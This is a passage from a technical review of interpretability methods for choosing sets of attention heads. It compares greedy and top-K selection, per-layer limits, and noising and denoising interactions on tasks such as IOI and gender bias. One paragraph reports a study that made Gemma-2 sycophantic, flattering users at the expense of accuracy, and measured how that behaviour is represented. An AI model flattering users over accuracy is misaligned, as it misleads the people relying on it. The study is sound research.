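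Vig and colleagues measured how the joint effect of a set of heads on gender bias in GPT-2 changes as heads are added. They used the sentences in which they changed "she" to "he" and swapped the heads' attention weights. They compared two ways of growing the set. TOP-K adds heads in order of their individual effects. GREEDY starts with the strongest head, then at each step tests every remaining head together with the set and adds the one that raises the joint effect most.

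If the heads' effects added up, TOP-K and GREEDY would choose the same heads in the same order, because each head would contribute the same amount whatever was already in the set. GREEDY helps when heads' effects overlap, because it skips a strong head if the set already produces its effect. But it takes far more computation. Choosing ten of 144 heads takes 144 + 143 + … + 135 = 1,395 interventions per prompt pair, while TOP-K takes 144, one per head. Choosing 100 of Llama 2 70B's 5,120 heads with GREEDY would take about 507,000.

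In GPT-2 small, ten heads had the same joint effect as all 144. The first six that GREEDY selected came from layers 4 and 5. Vig and colleagues had not restricted the selection by layer, and six heads picked at random would all fall within two layers less than once in a thousand tries, so this concentration is a finding about the model. When they intervened on all the heads in one layer at a time, the middle layers again had the largest effects.

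Ten heads reach the same effect as all 144 because the contributions of the other 134 roughly cancel, not because those heads do nothing. Vig and colleagues report that many heads reduce the effect, so the figure for all 144 is a net result.

The percentage of heads needed was fairly stable across model sizes. On the Winobias sentences, it was 6% in DistilGPT-2 (a compressed version of GPT-2 with 72 heads), 7% in GPT-2 small, 8% in GPT-2 medium and 6% in GPT-2 large. The number of heads rose from about four in DistilGPT-2 to more than 40 in GPT-2 large. On a second dataset, Winogender, the percentage was 4% to 5%. A percentage would therefore have transferred between these models much better than a fixed K, though it would still have depended on the dataset.

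The heads' effects in this experiment were nearly additive, which favoured TOP-K. The sum of the individual effects differed from the joint effect of all heads by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on model size. For neurons in GPT-2 small, however, the individual effects summed to 4.0, while the joint effect of all neurons was 112.3. Some of that gap may come from measuring effects as proportional changes in a ratio, which compound when several neurons act together. GREEDY was too slow for so many neurons, so the researchers used TOP-K, adding 96 neurons at a time. TOP-K relies on individual scores, which were less informative about groups of neurons than about groups of heads.

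GREEDY can also miss the best set. A theorem guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result for a given K, but only if adding an element never lowers the total and returns diminish as the set grows. Vig and colleagues point out that head effects meet neither condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Curves for top-ranked and random heads

Removing enough heads will break any model, so a curve for the top-ranked heads needs a baseline. Two papers from June 2026 run the same intervention on random heads for this purpose.

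Tan and colleagues knocked out heads in order of score, replacing each head's output with its output from the corrupted run, and had the model generate its answer. Knocking out the top few heads, about 1% of the total, reduced retrieval accuracy from near-perfect to a small fraction. When they knocked out equal numbers of random heads, accuracy stayed near-perfect at first and remained much higher throughout. This is good evidence that the ranking finds heads that are necessary for retrieval, and the test measures whether the generated answer is right rather than the logit difference used to produce the ranking.

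It doesn't give a single value for K, though. Removing about five heads is enough to break retrieval, and 29 heads pass the 1% threshold. Yet the model performed noticeably worse when it was retrained with ordinary attention in only 10% of the heads (about 45) and linear attention in the rest than when 25% kept ordinary attention. Tan and colleagues suggest that their scores may be incomplete, or that their architecture and training can't preserve the ability with so few heads. The knockout and the retraining also test different things, since a behaviour can fail without five particular heads and still need many more to work.

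Gandikota and Bau studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 1,152 heads in its language part. They gave it six-panel comic strips and looked for heads that attend to the panel a question is about. They ranked heads by how strongly each one attended to that panel, not by causal effect, so their results illustrate the choice of K but don't test a causal ranking. They then forced the top K heads to attend to a chosen panel and checked whether the model's answer described it, which would happen one time in six by chance.

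The answer matched the chosen panel 45% of the time with 10 heads, 63% with 50 and 83% with 100, then fell to 76% with 150 and 73% with 200. Forcing all 1,152 heads brought the match rate below 1% because the model stopped producing coherent text. With random heads from layers 20 to 35, the match rate never exceeded 16%.

Gandikota and Bau used K = 100, where this curve peaks. That is a sensible choice for controlling the model, but the location of the peak depends on the harm the intervention does as well as on what the heads do. Intervening on each additional head gives more control over the answer but also loses whatever else that head was doing with the image. A less damaging intervention might have peaked at a different K with the same ranking. The 83% figure also comes from the same strips as the curve, and reporting the best of several noisy results makes it look slightly better than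 it is. With 3,000 answers behind each point, this bias is probably small.

The best K varied a lot between models. In the Qwen3-VL family it was 10 for the 2B model, 75 for the 4B, 100 for the 8B and 500 for the 32B, so reusing the 8B model's K would have been suboptimal for the other three.

### One head per layer

A unique-layer limit usually means the researcher works down the ranking, skips any head whose layer is already on the list, and stops at K heads. K can't exceed the number of layers. The language part of Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers, so a list of 100 heads would be impossible under this limit. Most of the top 100 heads in Gandikota and Bau's ranking lie between layers 20 and 28.

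A reasonable motive for limiting the list to different layers is that heads in different layers can form a chain, like the one on the IOI task that runs from the previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4 to the name movers in layers 9 and 10. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't use each other's output, so a list drawn from one layer can't contain such a chain. It may also include several heads that do the same job.

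No published study appears to test a one-per-layer limit directly against a plain list, so the following analysis is derived from the structure of a transformer and uses invented numbers. Suppose K = 3 and the highest restoring effects (PIEs) are these:

| Head | Effect | Plain list | One per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L5H3 | 0.40 | yes | yes |
| L5H7 | 0.35 | yes | no |
| L5H1 | 0.30 | yes | no |
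| L8H2 | 0.12 | no | yes |
| L9H4 | 0.10 | no | yes |
| Sum of the three | | 1.05 | 0.62 |

The plain list is entirely in layer 5, while the limited list spans three layers and has a much smaller sum. But the sums don't determine which list restores more of the behaviour when the researcher patches all three heads at once. Suppose the effects in the limited list add, so that its joint effect is 0.62. If the three layer-5 heads are largely redundant, their joint effect might be only 0.45, and the limited list is better. If their effects also add, their joint effect is 1.05, and the limited list restores 0.43 less. The limited list is therefore better only if redundancy reduces the joint effect of the layer-5 heads by more than 0.43, or about 41% of their sum.

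Patching each list as a group shows which case applies, and takes one extra run per list for each prompt pair. GREEDY would also find the better list in both cases, because it measures the overlap between heads in the same layer, which the limit only assumes. If the layer-5 heads are redundant, GREEDY selects L5H3, then L8H2 and L9H4, because the other two layer-5 heads add at most 0.05. If their effects add, it selects all three layer-5 heads. This assumes that adding a layer-5 head never lowers the joint effect.

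The assumption that effects add across layers is also doubtful, most clearly when heads form a chain. Suppose L8H2 affects the answer only by passing on what L5H3 wrote. Patching L5H3's clean output into the corrupted run then already restores L8H2, so patching L8H2 as well changes nothing, and the limited list's joint effect is now 0.50. If L9H4 is the next link in the chain, the joint effect falls to 0.40, below even that of the redundant layer-5 list. A researcher who spreads the list over layers to catch a chain may therefore end up with heads whose joint effect is hardly larger than the first head's effect alone. The chain is still real, but a joint effect is a poor way to detect it, and path patching from one head to the next is a more direct test.

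A list that spans several layers doesn't show that the behaviour is spread over them if a rule imposed the spread. With K = 3, a one-per-layer list covers three layers for every behaviour in every model, and with K = 12 it covers all of GPT-2 small. This would happen even if the scores were random. Even without a limit, three random heads from GPT-2 small fall in three different layers 78% of the time, so a short list that covers several layers is weak evidence that the behaviour is spread over them. All three fall in the same layer only about 0.5% of the time. The plain list in the example therefore shows something that the limited list hides, which is that the strongest single-head effects are all in layer 5.

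### What the limit would remove from real lists

For each of five sizes of GPT-2, Vig and colleagues name the three heads with the largest effects on Winobias and show where each one attends in an example sentence. In every model, two of the three are in the same layer. The "stereotypical candidate" in the table is the person a stereotype would match with the pronoun, such as the nurse for "she".

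| Model | Top three heads | Where the two heads from one layer attend |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | L3H1, L3H6, L2H6 | L3H1: the stereotypical candidate; L3H6: spread roughly evenly |
| GPT-2 small | L5H10, L5H8, L4H6 | L5H10: the stereotypical candidate; L5H8: the words after it |
| GPT-2 medium | L10H12, L10H9, L6H15 | L10H12: the stereotypical candidate; L10H9: the words after it |
| GPT-2 large | L16H5, L16H19, L15H6 | L16H5: the stereotypical candidate and sometimes the next word; L16H19: the words after the other candidate |
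| GPT-2 XL | L16H5, L16H24, L17H10 | L16H5: the word after the stereotypical candidate; L16H24: the words after the other candidate |

For this behaviour, limiting the list to one head per layer would probably discard useful heads. In each model, two of the top three heads share a layer, so the limit would remove one of them. The two heads attend to different places, which suggests that they have different functions, though one example sentence can't prove it. The heads' effects on this task are also nearly additive, which would be odd if many of the strongest ones were duplicates.

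On IOI, a limit of one head per layer would remove many more heads. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads occupy 11 layers, so at least 15 would have to go. Layers 7 and 8 contain two S-inhibition heads each, and layer 9 contains two of the three name movers. Layer 10 contains six of the 26 heads, including the name mover L10H0 and the negative name mover L10H7. Only one of the six could stay, and a ranking by absolute effect might keep L10H7, which lowers the right answer's logit.

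The limit wouldn't remove all the redundancy, either. It uses a shared layer as a sign of a shared function, but on this task heads in different layers also share functions. L9H6 and L9H9 do much the same job, so dropping one might lose little. But L10H0 also does that job, and the backup name movers are spread over layers 9, 10 and 11.

### Quotas and minimums in HydraHead

The closest published evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who compared several ways of distributing heads over layers. They used quotas and minimums per layer rather than a maximum of one, and measured performance after converting and retraining the model rather than by patching. The table gives accuracy on finding a single hidden fact in documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, which the original model could handle, and in documents of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens.

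| Heads kept | How they were chosen | Shorter documents | Longer documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 (25%) | random, any layer | 59.4% | 33.0% |
| 112 | random, 4 in each layer | 87.1% | 65.3% |
| 112 | top 4 in each layer | 91.1% | 65.2% |
| 112 | top 112 overall | 98.7% | 81.7% |
| 112 | top overall, at least 1 in each layer | 96.3% | 83.9% |
| 56 (12.5%) | top overall | 81.4% | 58.1% |
| 56 | top overall, at least 1 in each layer | 88.7% | 81.0% |
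| about 45 (10%) | top overall | 89.1% | 60.6% |
| about 45 | top overall, at least 1 in each layer | 90.1% | 72.7% |

Keeping the same number of heads in every layer did worse than using the unrestricted ranking, because it keeps unimportant heads in some layers and drops important ones in others. On longer documents, choosing the top four heads in each layer was no better than choosing four at random. Most of the ranking's value at that length seems to have come from determining how many heads to keep in each layer. An equal quota prevents the ranking from determining this, as does a limit of one head per layer.

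Requiring at least one head per layer helped when few heads were left, but made little difference when 25% were left. With 56 heads, it raised accuracy on longer documents by 23 percentage points. Tan and colleagues argue that a strict ranking leaves many layers (nearly half in the 10% version) with only linear attention, which disrupts the flow of information through the network. This is a reason to spread heads out when building a new model, but it doesn't show that retrieval in the original model happens in every layer, since random heads also worked much better when each layer had four of them.

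Variation between training runs could explain the smaller differences in the table. On shorter documents, for example, the unrestricted ranking did better with about 45 heads than with 56, although the larger set should contain the smaller one.

### Screening layers before scoring heads

Tan and colleagues also used layers to save computation. They patched all 16 heads of a layer at once, then scored individual heads only in the layers that passed this screen. If ten of the 28 layers passed, for example, each prompt pair would take 28 + 160 = 188 patched runs instead of 448. The screen limits which layers are searched, but the final list can include any number of heads from a layer that passed.

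A screen can miss a layer whose heads oppose each other. If one head in a layer has an effect of +0.50 and another −0.45, the layer's joint effect may be only about 0.05. A researcher who drops that layer loses two heads that a ranking by absolute effect would have put near the top. Layer 10 on the IOI task is an obvious candidate. Redundancy causes the opposite problem when the researcher puts corrupted activations into a clean run. Two heads that can stand in for each other may each have little effect when corrupted alone, while corrupting the whole layer has a large effect. The layer then passes the screen, but none of its heads scores highly. Such a layer is worth a closer look, but a researcher who scores only single heads would not notice it.

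Gandikota and Bau's results suggest that a search by layer can find the layers that contain most of the top heads. Before they looked for heads, they compared the model's activations on questions that told it to read the comic in reverse with those on normal questions. They added the average difference to the residual stream at one layer at a time. This made the model count panels from the other end, but only at layers 20 to 28. They then searched all 1,152 heads without using this result, and most of the top-ranked heads were in the same layers.

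But the layer test worked well for only one behaviour. When Gandikota and Bau repeated it for all 720 orders of six panels, reverse order reached 91.3% accuracy, while the others reached around 40%. The model could follow any of these orders when prompted to. A screen based on one of the other orders might not have identified layers 20 to 28 so clearly.

### Normalising scores within a layer

Some methods compare each head with the rest of its layer before ranking. MaskCD, one of the methods that Gandikota and Bau used as a baseline, measures how much attention each head pays to the image and converts this into a z-score:

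z = (head's score − mean score in its layer) / standard deviation in its layer

The original method selects heads with z above 2.5. For their comparison, Gandikota and Bau instead sorted all heads by z and kept the top K.

This cut-off also limits how many heads each layer can contribute. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + c²) of any set of numbers can be c or more standard deviations above the mean. For c = 2.5, that is 13.8%, so a layer with 32 heads can contribute at most four. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads per layer, the limit would be one.

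Sorting by z can also reverse the order of heads in different layers. If every other head in layers 5, 8 and 9 of the invented example has no effect, L5H3 has a z of only 2.04 despite its effect of 0.40, because the other two strong heads in layer 5 raise the mean and the standard deviation. L8H2 and L9H4 are each the only active head in their layer, so both have a z of 3.32, as would a lone head with an effect of 0.001. If no other layer is active, the top three by z are L8H2, L9H4 and L5H3, the same heads that the one-per-layer limit selects.

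Normalising scores makes sense if they differ between layers for reasons unrelated to importance, which could well be true of raw attention. Indirect effects don't need it because they all measure a change in the same output, so an effect of 0.40 logits means the same thing in layer 5 as in layer 9.

In Gandikota and Bau's experiment, using the top ten heads from the MaskCD ranking redirected the model's answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for the top ten from their own ranking. With 100 heads, the figures were 69.0% and 83.1%. This comparison can't show how much harm the normalisation does, because the two rankings would differ even without the z-scores. MaskCD is designed to find heads that attend to the image in general, while their score is for finding heads that follow the panel in question.

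### Intervening on whole layers

A researcher can also patch or ablate every head in the layers that the listed heads come from. In the invented example, the plain list gives layer 5, which has 12 heads in GPT-2 small, and the one-per-layer list gives layers 5, 8 and 9, which have 36. The 36 include L5H7 and L5H1, which the one-per-layer limit had excluded, and 31 heads that were on neither list.

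If the intervention works, the researcher has evidence about the layers but no longer about the heads, because any of the 33 heads outside the one-per-layer list could be responsible. Any other list covering the same three layers would give the same result, including one made of the weakest head in each.

How much this matters depends on how similar the heads in a layer are, and in Qwen3-1.7B they differ a lot. Tan and colleagues found ten layers that contain both a critical head and several that the model could do without. They also measured the inequality within each layer using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all heads are equally important and close to 1 if one head has nearly all the importance. It averaged 0.62.

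They also built versions of the model that kept ordinary attention in a quarter of the layers, rather than in a quarter of the heads. With the same kind of linear attention elsewhere, the layer version found a single hidden fact 47.6% of the time in shorter documents and 7.0% in longer ones. Their final head-by-head version found it 98.5% and 87.5% of the time. The layer version took its choice of layers from an earlier method rather than from the head scores, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of moving from heads to layers. The gap is still a reason not to assume that a good list of heads can be replaced by the layers they come from.

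## Interactions between heads that single-head scores miss

When a researcher patches one head, the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt (noising) or the corrupted prompt (denoising). If the head's effect differs between the two settings, part of the effect depends on other components and cannot be attributed to that head alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculate this part, called the interaction, from the same runs that give the PIE and NIE, and report it for all 26 heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

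### NIE = PIE + INT

The four runs differ in which prompt the rest of the model processes and which prompt supplies the head's output.

| | Corrupted head | Clean head |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model on the corrupted prompt | Y(a') | Y(a', M(a)) |
| Rest of the model on the clean prompt | Y(a, M(a')) | Y(a) |

The PIE is the rise from left to right in the top row, and the NIE is the rise in the bottom row. The interaction, INT, is the difference between the two:

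INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')

Suppose the scores are 0 and 2.5 in the top row, and 3.2 and 3.5 in the bottom row. The PIE is 2.5, the NIE is 0.3 and INT is −2.2. This head has a large effect when it is the only clean part of the model, but adds little when the rest is clean too.

The rest of the model also has an effect without the head. This is the pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a'), which is 3.2 in the example. The total effect is then

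TE = PIE + PDE + INT = 2.5 + 3.2 − 2.2 = 3.5.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the PIE as the effect that flows only through the head, and the NIE as that effect plus an interaction. Their reason is that every head has a bypass. The residual stream carries information from earlier layers around the head, and the other heads in its layer write to the same stream. In a denoising run the bypass keeps its corrupted value, so anything from the clean prompt must have come through the patched head. But the PIE measures what the head does in a corrupted context, so a head that needs clean input elsewhere in the model will have a PIE near zero, however much the behaviour depends on that head.

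### What makes the interaction large

Let x be 1 if the head's output is clean and 0 if it is corrupted, and let y be the same for the bypass. Three simple formulas for the score give three different results:

| Score | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| xy | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| x + y − xy | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The formula xy is an AND gate, because the score is 1 only if both inputs are clean, and x + y − xy is an OR gate, because one clean input is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda explained the difference between noising and denoising in these terms in 2024.

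In a real model, let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream at the point where the head writes into the final score. Let δ_M be the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in the bypass. The four runs then sit at the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. If Ψ is flat over this parallelogram, a step along δ_M changes the score by the same amount on both sides, and the PIE equals the NIE. If Ψ curves, they can differ:

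INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. For the score xy, the second derivative with respect to x and y is 1 everywhere and both changes have size 1, so INT is 1. The formula also gives an upper bound:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (the greatest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram)

The interaction must therefore be small if the two prompts produce nearly the same head output or nearly the same bypass, or if the later layers respond almost linearly. Large differences in head output and bypass don't guarantee a large interaction, because Ψ might not curve in the relevant directions. For six IOI heads, though, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched output from its clean value to its corrupted one, and the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

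Some standard test models have almost no interactions. Tracr compiles hand-written programs into transformer weights, so researchers know in advance how the resulting models work. In 99 of 129 such models, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input. Tracr keeps each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, so effects usually add. Doing well on these models is therefore not evidence that a ranking method can handle interactions in a trained model.

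### How far the two rankings agree

The bound helps explain why NIE and PIE rank heads in almost the same order on subject-verb agreement but not on IOI with three unrelated names. Replacing all the names changes both the head and its bypass a lot, which allows a large interaction. Vig and colleagues' gender-bias task falls in between, with a rank correlation of 0.603 in GPT-2 small.

The correlation can be even lower in larger GPT-2 models. On Greater-Than, where the model must complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, it falls from 0.513 in GPT-2 small to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ran the comparison on Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, but left out Greater-Than for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 because those models don't produce the two-digit ending as a single token. Their head-by-head analysis covers only GPT-2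 small.

The paper attributes the differences between tasks to how similar the clean and corrupted prompts are, but similarity is only a rough guide. In the Greater-Than prompts examined in detail, the corrupted version changes only the last two digits of the first year, to 01. The bound depends on how far the activations move, and changing one number can apparently move them a lot.

A correlation over all heads also weights the order of heads with almost no effect as much as the order of the top heads, so a low value could come mostly from noise among unimportant heads. On IOI it doesn't, because the two measures differ on some of the strongest heads in the model.

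### Which heads each ranking misses

The ranks below are signed, out of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt.

| Head | Class | PIE | INT | NIE | PIE rank | NIE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H0 | name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 | 3 | 10 |
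| L10H10 | backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | duplicate-token | +0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L4H11 | previous-token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Putting L9H9's clean output into the corrupted run multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 13, but corrupting the same head in the clean run divides them by only 1.3. A negative interaction cancels nearly all of the head's PIE, so it ranks much lower by NIE than by PIE.

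L9H6 attends to "Mary" and raises that name's logit, yet the model does slightly better on the clean prompt when a researcher corrupts this head. A ranking by absolute NIE would put L9H6 ninth, high enough to make most lists, but the sign of its NIE suggests that it works against the right answer.

The four backup heads that behave most like name movers also rank lower by NIE (between 15 and 128) than by PIE (between 4 and 12).

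Ranking by PIE has the opposite problem, because it misses the heads that determine which name to discard. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are all in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is by PIE. The S-inhibition head L8H6 ranks first by NIE and 133rd by PIE.

This is mostly because the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John". L8H6's clean output can steer the name movers away from a name, but they have no "Mary" to copy, whereas L9H9's clean output already contains "Mary". With this corruption, the PIE identifies heads that carry the answer, and the NIE those that are necessary for producing it.

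Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest using the signs of PIE and INT as clues to a head's role. Name movers and similar backups typically have a positive PIE and a negative INT, heads earlier in the chain have a PIE near zero and a positive INT, and negative name movers have a negative PIE and a positive INT. This works fairly well for IOI, but Wang and colleagues had already labelled the heads. Even in IOI there are exceptions, such as the backup head L9H7, which has a positive INT (+0.181). In a model whose heads have less distinct functions, the same signs could result from a mixture of several relationships.

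All these figures are means over 1,000 prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across pairs is larger than the mean, so the means are much less informative about any one sentence.

### Patching several heads together

INT describes how one head interacts with everything else. When a researcher corrupts two heads, A and B, they can also interact with each other:

joint effect = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

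The last term is the cross-interaction. It equals the change in A's NIE once B is already corrupted, and also the change in B's NIE once A is. For a larger set of heads, the joint effect is the sum of the single NIEs plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more heads. Splitting each NIE gives

joint effect = sum of PIEs + sum of INTs + sum of xINTs.

The 26 IOI heads have 325 pairs and about 67 million subsets of two or more, too many to measure every interaction term, but the sum of these terms is easy to find. The published PIEs of the 26 heads add up to 3.51 and their INTs to 2.15, for a total of 5.66. Corrupting all 26 heads together lowers the logit difference by only 4.75, so the cross-interactions must total about −0.91. The sum of the single-head scores is therefore 19% larger than the joint effect.

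This overstatement arises partly because adding the scores of heads in a chain counts some of the same signal twice. L5H5 detects the repeated name and L8H6 passes that information on, so corrupting L5H5 leaves L8H6 with less to pass on. Their NIEs of 1.082 and 1.214 add up to 2.296, but their cross-interaction is −0.503, so corrupting both has a total effect of 1.793. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head, and every cross-interaction was negative.

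Components that do similar jobs have positive cross-interactions under noising, because each matters more when the other is gone. On the Greater-Than task, ablating the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops.

When the joint effect of two heads is smaller than the sum of their individual effects, the heads may be redundant or they may form a chain. In a denoising experiment, the result may indicate redundancy, since one clean head can already restore what the other would have restored. In a noising experiment, a chain is more likely.

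Cross-interactions also explain an odd result about the whole model. Corrupting all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 for the circuit alone, although the circuit is part of the larger set. (MLPs and embeddings still process the clean prompt in both cases.) The same was true on 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. The 118 heads outside the circuit have a joint effect of 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help the model. With the circuit corrupted, corrupting them too raises the logit difference by 1.08, so in that state they push towards the wrong name. The difference between the two gives a cross-interaction of −2.52:

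4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68

If a researcher used the effect of corrupting every head as the maximum, 26 heads would account for 129% of it, so the percentage can't sensibly be interpreted as a share of the behaviour.

### Backup heads and self-repair

GPT-2 small can still do IOI without its name movers. This is an example of self-repair, where changes in later components make up for an ablated one. Self-repair is a problem for noising because a head with a good substitute can have an NIE near zero.

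The name "backup name mover" suggests a spare head that switches on when the main ones fail. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each backup head's NIE and how far it changed when they corrupted the name movers as well:

| Backup head | NIE, name movers intact | NIE, name movers corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | +0.113 | +0.098 |
| L10H6 | +0.177 | +0.274 |
| L10H1 | +0.110 | +0.127 |
| L9H0 | −0.024 | −0.015 |
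| L9H7 | +0.336 | +0.364 |
| L10H2 | +0.052 | +0.312 |
| L11H9 | +0.045 | +0.111 |
| L11H2 | −0.359 | +0.237 |

The top four heads in the table are the ones that resemble name movers, and three of them contribute about the same whether or not the name movers work. The biggest changes are in L10H2 and in L11H2, which goes from hurting the model to helping it, and neither behaves much like a name mover.

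"Backup" describes only some of the eight heads, but that doesn't mean Wang and colleagues made a mistake. They selected heads whose direct effect was large enough after the knockout, and a head can meet that criterion even if the knockout didn't change it. They also measured direct effects under mean ablation, whereas the NIE includes effects through later layers.

The largest response to losing the name movers comes from the negative name mover L10H7, which is not one of the backup heads. Its NIE is −1.25 normally and +0.27 when the name movers are corrupted, a change of about 1.5, compared with 1.06 for all eight backup heads combined. Since a cross-interaction is symmetric, the effect of corrupting the name movers would be about 1.5 larger if L10H7 were already corrupted. A good part of the self-repair on IOI therefore comes from L10H7 no longer opposing the behaviour. This may also partly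 explain why L9H9 and L9H6 have such low NIEs, since both are in layer 9 and can influence L10H7.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found a similar gap between what can produce a behaviour and what the behaviour requires. In *Gotta Catch them all*, they studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They used persona prompts to make Gemma-2 sycophantic out of warmth, to flatter, or to avoid conflict. A few directions in the residual stream captured most of the difference between the model's activations on these prompts and on a neutral prompt.

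Adding eight of these directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the shift in behaviour for flattery, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing such directions from a sycophantic run had very little effect. The highest score was 0.063, on a scale where random directions score 0 and zeroing the whole layer scores 1.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents sycophancy redundantly. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one measures behaviour and the other measures changes in next-token probabilities. They also removed the directions at only one layer and only at the last token, so later layers could still recover the information from elsewhere in the prompt. Because the experiment tested directions rather than heads, it supports the general point about sufficiency and necessity but can't show that a ranked list of heads would miss anything.

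### When head effects nearly add

Vig and colleagues found that head effects on gender bias in GPT-2 were nearly additive, which seems to show that interactions don't matter much. The bound on INT explains how this near-additivity could arise. Changing only "she" to "he" keeps the head outputs and the bypass close to their original values, and patching only the attention weights probably made the changes even smaller.

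Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) returned to the same task in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, testing pairs of heads in three layers of GPT-2 small. The joint effect of a pair differed from the sum of the two heads' individual effects by between about −0.0004 and +0.0048. They correctly present this as evidence of nonlinearity, but even the largest difference is only 4% of the joint effect of a well-chosen set of heads, which is around 0.12.

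They also developed a gradient-based method for finding the best set directly. It gives every head a mask value m between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the head alone, 1 replaces its attention weights with those from the other prompt, and values in between mix the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks at once to minimise

1 / (1 + effect) + λ₁ × (sum of m) + λ₂ × (sum of m(1 − m)).

The λ₁ term penalises large sets, and the λ₂ term pushes each mask towards 0 or 1. The method increases both penalties during training and stops when few enough heads have a mask above 0.5. It took 1.6 minutes in GPT-2 medium on the Winogender sentences, compared with 2.8 minutes for scoring heads individually and 357 minutes for greedy search.

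The table shows the joint effect on WinoBias of the heads each method selected, measured as a proportional change in the ratio between the two endings.

| Model | 10% of heads, top K | 10%, gradient search | 40% of heads, top K | 40%, gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.108 | 0.109 | 0.114 | 0.119 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.374 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.404 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.523 | 0.546 | 0.539 | 0.576 |
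| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.089 | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.752 | 0.415 | 2.747 |

In the GPT-2 models and Qwen3-1.7B, searching for heads jointly improves the result by 1% to 7%, so the individual scores were nearly good enough. They were not good enough in Llama-3.2-1B, where the top-K set with 10% of the heads did worse than the best of 1,000 random sets, which scored 0.322. The measure is a ratio, so several small effects can compound, but taking logarithms of the averages still leaves nearly a fourfold gap with 40% of the heads. A few sentences with extreme ratios could account for some of the remaining gap.

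The prompts were the same for every model, so similar prompts don't guarantee that effects will add. The later layers also have to respond almost linearly over the relevant range, and that can't be predicted from results on GPT-2.

Gradient search can also do worse than taking the top-K heads. On Winogender in Llama-3.2-1B, with 10% of the heads, it reached 0.366, while the top-K set reached 0.450. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't guarantee the best set and that the penalties need tuning. Their method also optimises for the largest joint effect, so it favours sets that are good for changing the output, but it doesn't separate the heads' individual contributions or show how they work together.

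### Searching without testing every combination

Testing every pair of heads takes 10,296 runs per prompt pair in GPT-2 small and 523,776 in Llama 3.1 8B, and would still miss interactions among three or more heads. Knocking out heads in groups takes fewer tests, but the researcher needs some idea of which heads belong together. Wang and colleagues could knock out the name movers as a group because they had already worked out what those heads did.

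Greedy search accounts for overlap with the heads already selected, but it misses two heads that replace each other perfectly, because neither improves the score until the other has been selected.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly compared greedy search with single-head scores in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They looked for the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal most damages an ability, setting head outputs to zero and measuring accuracy. They also tried a method based on random masks. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating the five heads each method chose.

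| Task | Greedy, 5,120 evaluations | Single-head scores, 1,024 | Random masks, 100 or 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | −55.4 | −47.9 | −48.4 |
| Writing code | −20.0 | −17.0 | −16.0 |
| Swearing | −87.5 | −59.9 | −85.4 |
| Rhyming | −59.3 | −43.4 | −34.5 |

Greedy search did better than single-head scores every time, by 3 points on code and 28 on swearing. The loss from scoring heads separately evidently depends on the ability.

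The random-mask method ablates many heads at once. Each mask removes a different random subset, and the researcher records the model's accuracy. If Φ is a table with a row for each mask, a column for each head and a 1 wherever the mask removes the head, the method fits

y = β₀ + Φx + ε,

where y is the list of accuracies, β₀ is the baseline and x contains one estimated effect per head. A penalty on the total size of x drives most of its entries to zero. This makes it possible to estimate 1,024 effects from 100 measurements, provided that only a few heads matter.

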